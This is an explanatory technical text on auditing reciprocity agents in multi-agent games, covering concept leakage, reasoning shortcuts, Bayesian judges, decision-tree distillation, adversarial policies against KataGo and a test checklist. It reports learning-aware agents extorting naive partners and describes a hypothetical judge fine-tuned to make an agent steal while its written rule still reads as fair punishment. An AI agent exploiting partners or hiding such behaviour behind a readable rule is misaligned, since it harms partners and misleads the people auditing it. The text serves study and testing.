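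Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that it makes models harder to interpret and correct. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will be inaccurate. He compared two models that identified birds using 22 concepts. One also had 500 unlabelled channels for other information, and he trained it to give the right answer when someone supplied the correct values for all the concepts.

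The model with the extra channels was right 73.3 per cent of the time and the stricter one 47.6 per cent, though they scored almost the same on recognising the concepts (93.7 and 93.9). They also relied on much the same evidence, sharing an average of 4.3 of the five inputs that counted most towards each species, about as many as two strict models from separate training runs shared. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts offers no better one.

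In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) accept that some leakage is useful but prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage do not guarantee that a correction helps. In their experiments, models trained to do well when a person corrects every concept still sometimes got worse when the person corrected only some. Few users will check hundreds of concepts, so most corrections will be partial. Penalizing every correction that increased the error greatly reduced the problem.

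A reciprocity agent with a hand-written rule avoids the usual cause of leakage, which is that training can adjust the two stages to suit each other. Nobody trains the rule, and in the agents that switch between policies, no training signal rewards the judge for what the rule does with its verdicts. Parisini and colleagues find no leakage in models whose stages train separately and pass on only yes-or-no concepts. (According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025), yes-or-no concepts weaken leakage without ending it, so the separate training probably matters too.)

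An engineer could easily lose this protection by fine-tuning the judge to raise the agent's own score with the rule in place. The judge might then learn to output a large debit whenever punishing the partner would raise that score, such as when the agent is standing beside one of the partner's coins. The agent would be stealing, even though the written rule would still be "punish a partner that has gained too much by cheating".

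Partial correction can do harm even without such fine-tuning. Suppose a judge overestimates debits, and its designer has raised the threshold from 1 point to 2 to stop false alarms. If someone later removes the bias but leaves the threshold at 2, a partner can steal coins worth nearly twice as much before the agent reacts.

### Reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic systems

Neuro-symbolic systems are a closer match, because a person often writes the second stage. Networks first translate raw input into symbols, and logical rules then derive an answer from the symbols. Training often supplies only the correct answers, not the correct symbols, so the networks can learn a reasoning shortcut, which is a wrong assignment of meanings to symbols that still produces the right answers.

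In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe a car with the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". Both conditions lead to the same action, so a network can learn to label either one as a red light. The car still stops every time it should, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it would give a red light as the reason.

An engineer then adds an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. The car meets a pedestrian during an emergency, reports a red light and no pedestrian, and drives on. The new rule is sensible and the program applies it correctly. Formal verification would not help either, since a proof that the car always stops for the symbol "pedestrian" does not establish that it stops for people on the road. Marconato and colleagues observe that readers tend to trust symbol names because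 in ordinary logic programming they are right by construction.

Such shortcuts can be very common. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) trained a standard system, DeepProbLog, on a task with handwritten digits. The system scored 4 per cent for recognising individual digits, on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. With a new method and one labelled example of each digit, the score rose to 96 per cent. On a second task, with geometric patterns, it rose from 25 to 94 per cent. A few labels can therefore greatly improve how well a system recognises concepts, at least in tasks whose concepts form distinct clusters.

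Checking the rules for shortcuts beforehand is harder. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of them is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set. Finding the smallest repair is hard in the same way. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) adds that a network may satisfy the rules trivially, without learning any of the intended concepts.

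Judges in reciprocity agents mostly learn from rewards or labelled recordings, not from whether the rule's final output was right, so they have less opportunity to develop reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. But researchers usually test the finished agents by their scores, which can't show that a judge has learned the wrong meaning if the agent still behaves correctly. For example, Wang and colleagues' detector seems mainly to count shots, but it passed its tests with partners whose shots did reflect how cooperative they were.

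The car's emergency exception also has a counterpart. Suppose a judge in Coins has learned to register a theft when the partner heads for the agent's coin, and in training every such approach ended in a theft. A rule that punishes for 20 steps will work well. The designer then decides a milder response would be fairer and has the agent take back one coin per theft. If the next partner often heads for the agent's coin and turns away, the agent will take coins in return for thefts that never happened. People feel free to edit the part of an agent they can read, and an edit can expose a previously harmless error.

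### Reciprocity that is learned throughout

Some agents have no written rule for reciprocity. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) train a network that reads the history of many successive games with the same partner and chooses every move. Ordinary training adjusts an agent's policy after each batch of games to earn more in similar games. Learning-aware training also credits each move with its effect on later games, after the partner has learned from it. The agent receives no definition of cooperation, no rule for when to punish and no description of what kind of partner it has.

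In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents cooperated with one another but extorted ordinary learners, pushing them into cooperating on unfair terms. They defected little while the partner was still learning, then took advantage of the partner towards the end. In CleanUp-Lite, they got ordinary learners to do more of the cleaning. The learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by earlier methods.

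The agent infers from a partner's play how to treat it, so the partner can't tell from the agent's description how it will be treated. The description of the training doesn't help an auditor much more. Cooperation emerged when learning-aware agents trained in a mixed group with ordinary learners, but they ended in mutual defection when they trained only with each other. Meulemans and colleagues also examined Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, the older method that Stastny and colleagues used. With this method, agents that looked a few of their partner's learning steps ahead cooperated, while those that looked many steps ahead tried to extort each other.

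The Reciprocators fall between these agents and the ones with a written switch.

| Agent | What a person wrote | What a reader can tell before play |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Everything | Its response to every move |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | The debit formula, the threshold, the severity and the switching | That it opens by cooperating, and returns to cooperation after each punishment |
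| Reciprocators | An extra reward for returning benefits and harms | What training encourages, but not how far the agent learned it |
| Learning-aware agents | The training method and the mix of partners | Very little about how it will treat a particular partner |

Meulemans and colleagues' agent learns everything, which has practical advantages. It needs no simulator during play, no access to the partner's rewards and no cooperative policy prepared in advance. It also avoids the mismatch between a readable rule and an unreadable judge, but only because it has no readable rule.

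The written rule helps mainly by limiting the agent's reasons for acting. A reader can quickly confirm that approximate Markov tit-for-tat has no line that checks whether its partner is naive or would retaliate. Its scores in Coins fit that reading. Against an unconditional cooperator, which never retaliates and which a defector exploits heavily, it averaged 69 points to its partner's 65, so it took almost no advantage. As Grim's results show, the rule can't prevent a bad judge from causing the agent to punish an innocent partner, but a designer can trace that mistake to the judge, whereas a learning-aware agent that exploits a naive partner is doing what its training rewarded.

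## Ways to check or replace the learned parts

An engineer doesn't need a learned judge if the agent can measure something that reveals cheating. Eccles and colleagues' hand-coded niceness measures count events such as thefts, but someone has to find a suitable event for each game. Consequentialist conditional cooperation, the agent that judged by results in risky Pong, uses its own reward, which every game provides.

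### Judging by accumulated reward

The agent cooperates while its total reward is above a threshold, so a punishment lasts until the total recovers. A partner can end the punishment sooner by doing the agent favours, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize". Under approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a punishment runs for its k steps whatever the partner does.

The agent measures the total directly, but the threshold comes from simulations of trained policies. While it plays, the agent simulates 32 games between two cooperators and 32 between a cooperator and a defector, advancing each by one step at a time. Basing the threshold on a low percentile of the cooperators' totals allows for bad luck, an unfavourable starting position or a partner who cooperates differently from the agent. With 32 cooperative games, the 10th percentile is roughly the fourth-lowest total, so a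 few unlucky simulations can move the threshold. The simulations don't depend on what the real partner does, so an engineer could run many more of them beforehand and store the results.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two guarantees for games that go on forever. The threshold, T, is then an average reward per step, set between what the agent would get with a cooperator and what it would get with a defector. The guarantees are:

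- If the partner always follows the cooperative policy, both players' average rewards approach those of two cooperators.
- If the partner's play keeps the agent's long-run average below T, the partner's own average is no higher than that of two defectors, which is less than it would get from mutual cooperation.

The first holds because the agent's total keeps rising further above the threshold when its partner cooperates, until no ordinary run of bad luck can bring it back down. The second holds because an agent whose average stays below T ends up punishing permanently, and the partner's best reply is to defect as well.

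Like the theorem for approximate Markov tit-for-tat, these guarantees require interchangeable cooperative policies and punishing policies that form an equilibrium. They also require that the players' long-run averages don't depend on where the game starts. Harvest would fail this condition, because a map that the players have stripped bare yields nothing however well they behave afterward. Finally, an agent that switches between its two policies must earn at least as much from a cooperator as one that always cooperates. Peysakhovich and Lerer give an example where this fails, in which cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right. An agent that keeps switching may stay in the middle and earn nothing. To prevent this, they use a lower threshold for starting a punishment and a higher one for ending it, so that the agent keeps to one policy for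 longer.

The agent has no protection against a partner that will sacrifice its own reward to do harm, because the threat of a lower reward doesn't deter that partner.

In Fishery, a young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3. Fish mature as they swim across the lake, so a cooperator leaves the young ones for its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents and found that their rule kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting it fully. Training methods that rely on value networks could not produce cooperative policies in this game. The researchers suspect this is because a player observes nearly the same thing after eating a young fish as after letting it cross, although the two situations are worth very different amounts to the pair. Learning a debit would probably be difficult for the same reason.

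The agent fails in risky Pong because it has to wait for harm to occur, and in a 1,000-step game rare losses often come too late to deter cheating. This doesn't contradict the guarantees, because the average loss would become clear over a long enough game.

A designer can plot the agent's total reward and the threshold on one graph and see that the agent switched to defecting because the total fell below the threshold. The graph doesn't show why the total fell. The partner may have cheated, the agent may have had bad luck, or its own cooperative policy may have played badly in an unfamiliar position. In the last case, the agent punishes its partner for its own mistakes. If the real lake held half as many fish as the simulated one, the agent would treat every partner as a defector. For shortages that affect both players equally, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest comparing the two players' rewards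 instead, but then the agent has to see what its partner earns.

### Judging with stated hypotheses

Another kind of judge starts with a written list of what the partner might be and gives each possibility a probability. After each action, it updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule:

new probability of a type ∝ old probability × chance that this type would have taken the action

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built an agent of this kind, the Bayesian Reciprocator. In its basic version, the list has three types. A selfish player values only its own payoff, an altruist values everyone's equally, and a Reciprocator chooses the action that maximises

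own payoff + b × partner's payoff

where b is the probability it gives to the partner being a Reciprocator too. At the start, b is 0.5 and the other types share the rest equally.

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to give up 1 point so that the other gains 3, and each makes the wrong move 5 per cent of the time (an invented rate). Bob is a Reciprocator, so he gives if 3 × b is more than 1, or b is above one third. The table shows how his estimate changes when Alice keeps her point.

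| What happened before Alice kept | Bob's b before | Bob's b after |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 9% |
| Bob kept his own point by mistake | 50% | 66% |
| Both players gave twice | 67% | 66% |

In the first case, Bob stops giving. In the second, he takes into account that Alice had seen him keep, which would have led even a Reciprocator to keep, so this judge can recognise retaliation, unlike approximate Markov tit-for-tat. In the third, a mistake is the most likely explanation given Alice's record, and Bob forgives her without a separate rule for forgiveness.

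To judge Alice, Bob needs to know what she believes about him. Bob avoids an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs by assuming that Alice has drawn the correct conclusions from everything they have both seen.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in simulated populations whose members tend to copy players with higher payoffs. The payoffs and available choices changed at every meeting. With errors in 2.5 per cent of moves, the Reciprocator became the most common type when each pair met at least three times, but selfish players won when pairs met less often. With nine meetings, it outcompeted selfish players at any error rate below 30 per cent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the classic rules, including generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, failed when more than 10 per cent of moves were errors. The Reciprocator still did best at error rates two to three times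 as high.

These strong results come from tests in which the agent's list of hypotheses always included the types it would meet. A partner of an unlisted type would be harder to judge, because the agent would have to treat it as whichever listed type fitted best. The agent also copes worse with errors in what players see than with errors in what they do. When players met only once but everyone watched every meeting, cooperation survived even when more than 20 per cent of moves were wrong, but selfish players took over once 7.5 per cent of observations were wrong. Each Reciprocator assumes that the others saw what it saw, so misperceptions make their beliefs diverge. A network that reads screen images would introduce errors in what the agent sees.

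Applying this judge to Coins would also bring back trained policies. In the simulations, the payoffs of every option are known, so the agent can calculate what each type would do. In Coins, it would need networks to predict how a cooperator and a defector would move. Suppose that in some position the cooperative network steps left 0.5 per cent of the time and the defecting network does so half the time. A single left step by a cooperator from another training run would then multiply the judge's odds of defection by 100, which is a milder form of Grim's mistake. The judge's probabilities would still be clearly labelled, but their accuracy would depend on the networks.

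*Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) describes a simpler Bayesian tit-for-tat, in which a player estimates its partner's probabilities of cooperating and adopts them as its own. One variant cooperates somewhat less than the estimate, and another somewhat more. The method requires moves to be labelled as cooperation or defection, but not hypotheses about motives.

### Readable substitutes for the policies

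Replacing the judge leaves the cooperative and punishing policies as hard to interpret as before. An engineer could make them clearer by building them like the bottleneck models that identify birds, so that each move depends on named facts, such as whether the partner is nearer to the coin. These facts are easy to label because the game program already tracks them. The engineer could then change one fact at a time and see whether the move changes as it should.

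A policy that had to play Pong from a short list of facts could lose skill if the list omitted something that good play requires. Espinosa Zarlenga's strict bird model had the same problem. Adding unlabelled channels would restore the skill, but it would also hide part of the reasoning.

A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a move, is easier still to read. To copy a network into a tree, an engineer records the network's moves in many positions, fits a tree to them and lets the tree play. The engineer then records the moves the network would have made in the positions the tree reached, and fits the tree again. Without this last step, the tree would have no examples to learn from in positions that only its own mistakes lead to.

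A short decision tree could describe most cooperative play in Coins. An auditor could check that the branch for a coin of the partner's colour never ends with a step onto the coin. In Pong, small differences in paddle position determine whether a rally continues, so the tree would need many branches. With fewer, the agent would miss more balls and lose 2 points for each miss.

The share of moves on which the tree and the network agree is a poor measure of what is lost by replacing the network. A tree might agree with a cooperative network on 98 per cent of steps but still take the partner's coins, because it differs mainly when it stands next to one. Giving more weight to positions where a wrong move does more harm helps, but requires a reliable Q function. In group games, small errors can also combine. If the trees for both cleaners in Cleanup leave the river slightly too early, the apples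 may stop growing even though each tree copies its own network well. The engineer therefore has to measure the loss by having the trees play whole games together.

The tree also has to replace the network, because otherwise it only approximates what the network does. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, replacing the cooperative policy also changes how the debit is calculated, since the simulations use that policy for both players. The engineer would then have to recheck the threshold and the punishment lengths.

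### Training an opponent to find failures

When a network is too large to read, researchers can search for its failures by training a new opponent against a frozen copy of it. In the best-known example, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents against KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The opponents won more than 97 per cent of games by leading KataGo into blunders, even though amateurs could beat them. Training KataGo to resist the attack did not remove the weakness.

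Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to its training. The defended program stopped losing to the original opponent, but a new one won 91 per cent of games at a moderate search setting, after training with 6 per cent as much computation as the program.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training the program to beat it, for nine rounds. A new attacker then won 81 per cent of games with less than 5 per cent of the program's training computation, but only 4 per cent when the program searched eight times as much.
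- They built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. It lost 78 per cent of games to an opponent retrained against it.

Defending against any fixed attack was easy, so a program that beats every known attacker may still lose to a new one. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because training only against an equal opponent does little to make a program explore unusual positions. Most policies in reciprocity agents also come from self-play.

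The weakness may still exist. In an August 2026 livestream, the Go champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the strongest programs by deliberately playing foolishly, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), though his claim is only anecdotal. A month earlier, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 by playing well, but with a two-stone head start, as 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports.

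Ordinary matches between agents can miss such weaknesses. In a card game, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though it used only one such opponent per defence. The tournament scores for reciprocity agents have the same limitation because they come from matches with a few standard strategies.

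Hiding information from the opponent isn't a reliable defence either. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) trained teams of prey to escape from teams of predators that followed fixed policies, while restricting what the prey could see. The predators' performance fell to between 52 and 59 per cent of its usual level. Some of this drop reflected better evasion in general, because the usual level was measured against prey that moved in straight lines until they hit something. But prey trained with this method also did better than prey trained by self-play in nearly every setting. Retraining the predators against the attack was not enough to stop it.

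Go and pursuit are contests, so whatever hurts one side helps the other. In a social dilemma, an opponent trained only to lower the agent's score can do so by lowering both players' scores, which teaches the designer nothing about the agent's networks. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by requiring that the opponent's policy be the best reply to at least one possible partner. The opponent trains with a helper and maximises only its own reward, while the helper steers it towards policies that do badly when paired with the agent under test.

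In Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, this method found a partner with which a self-play agent scored only 4.6, though it scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving around the kitchen clockwise, but the partner moved anticlockwise, so each waited for the other to get out of the way.

An agent's score can depend heavily on the search used to find its partner. In a coin-collecting game, a self-play agent that normally scored 0.98 scored 0.96 with a partner found by one search, but 0.16 with a partner found by another. The second search looked for partners with which the agent did badly but a different player did well.

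The second search would suit reciprocity agents, although Lauffer and colleagues did not test any. It could look for a partner with which an unconditional cooperator scores well and the agent under test scores badly. Such a partner is probably cooperative, so the agent's low score would suggest false alarms. To find missed defections, an engineer can train a partner to maximize its own reward and check whether it earns more than a cooperator would. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a test of this kind in Coins, and the partner learned to cooperate. If a search finds a weakness, the designer can replay the game step by step to study it. A failed search does not rule out a weakness, because the search may have missed it.

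Searching for difficult situations takes less compute than training difficult opponents. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for game situations in which a fixed agent fails.

### A test list for one agent

Suppose an engineer has built approximate Markov tit-for-tat for Coins, with a learned debit network, a threshold of 1 point and games of 1,000 steps. These tests would cover most of the faults described so far:

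1. Measure the judge's errors with partners unlike those in training. These should include a cooperative policy from another training run, a hand-written cooperator that takes different routes, a player that stands still, a hand-written thief and the partners that the searches above produce. Play at least 300 games with each, and count false alarms and missed thefts separately. If a partner gets through 300 games without a false alarm, the true rate for that partner is probably below 1 per cent of games. The worst result matters more than the average.

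2. Check the debit network in off-path states. Coins is small enough for a program to calculate the exact value of every position under the fixed cooperative policies. The engineer can then compare the network's debit with the exact figure for every possible move, starting with thefts. In Pong, the engineer could insert random partner moves into saved games and compare the network's debits with long rollouts from those points.

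3. Save every debit, along with the position, the partner's move, the move the cooperative policy would have made, the running total and the countdown. With a cooperative partner, an average debit of only 0.001 per step would cause about one false alarm per game. If single debits typically vary by 0.1 and their errors are independent, 100,000 steps would measure the average to within about 0.0006. Errors that repeat in the same positions would require more steps.

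4. Set a maximum length for punishments, and record each time the agent would have exceeded it. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but a low limit can make theft profitable. A limit of 15 steps is enough to deter a theft worth 1 point if each step costs the partner 0.1 points, but not if it costs only 0.05. The engineer should therefore measure the cost per step before choosing the limit.

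5. Run the agent again with the true inputs, as Le Gléau and colleagues did. The game program knows when a player takes a coin of the wrong colour, so it can supply a debit of 1 for each theft and zero for everything else. The policies, the threshold and the sequence of new coins should stay the same. If safety and the incentive to cooperate improve sharply, the judge is at fault. If they stay low, the fault lies in the policies or the rule. Pong has no record of deliberate hard shots to supply. The nearest substitute is a debit averaged over thousands of rollouts, which removes the debit network's errors but still depends on the agent's trained policies.
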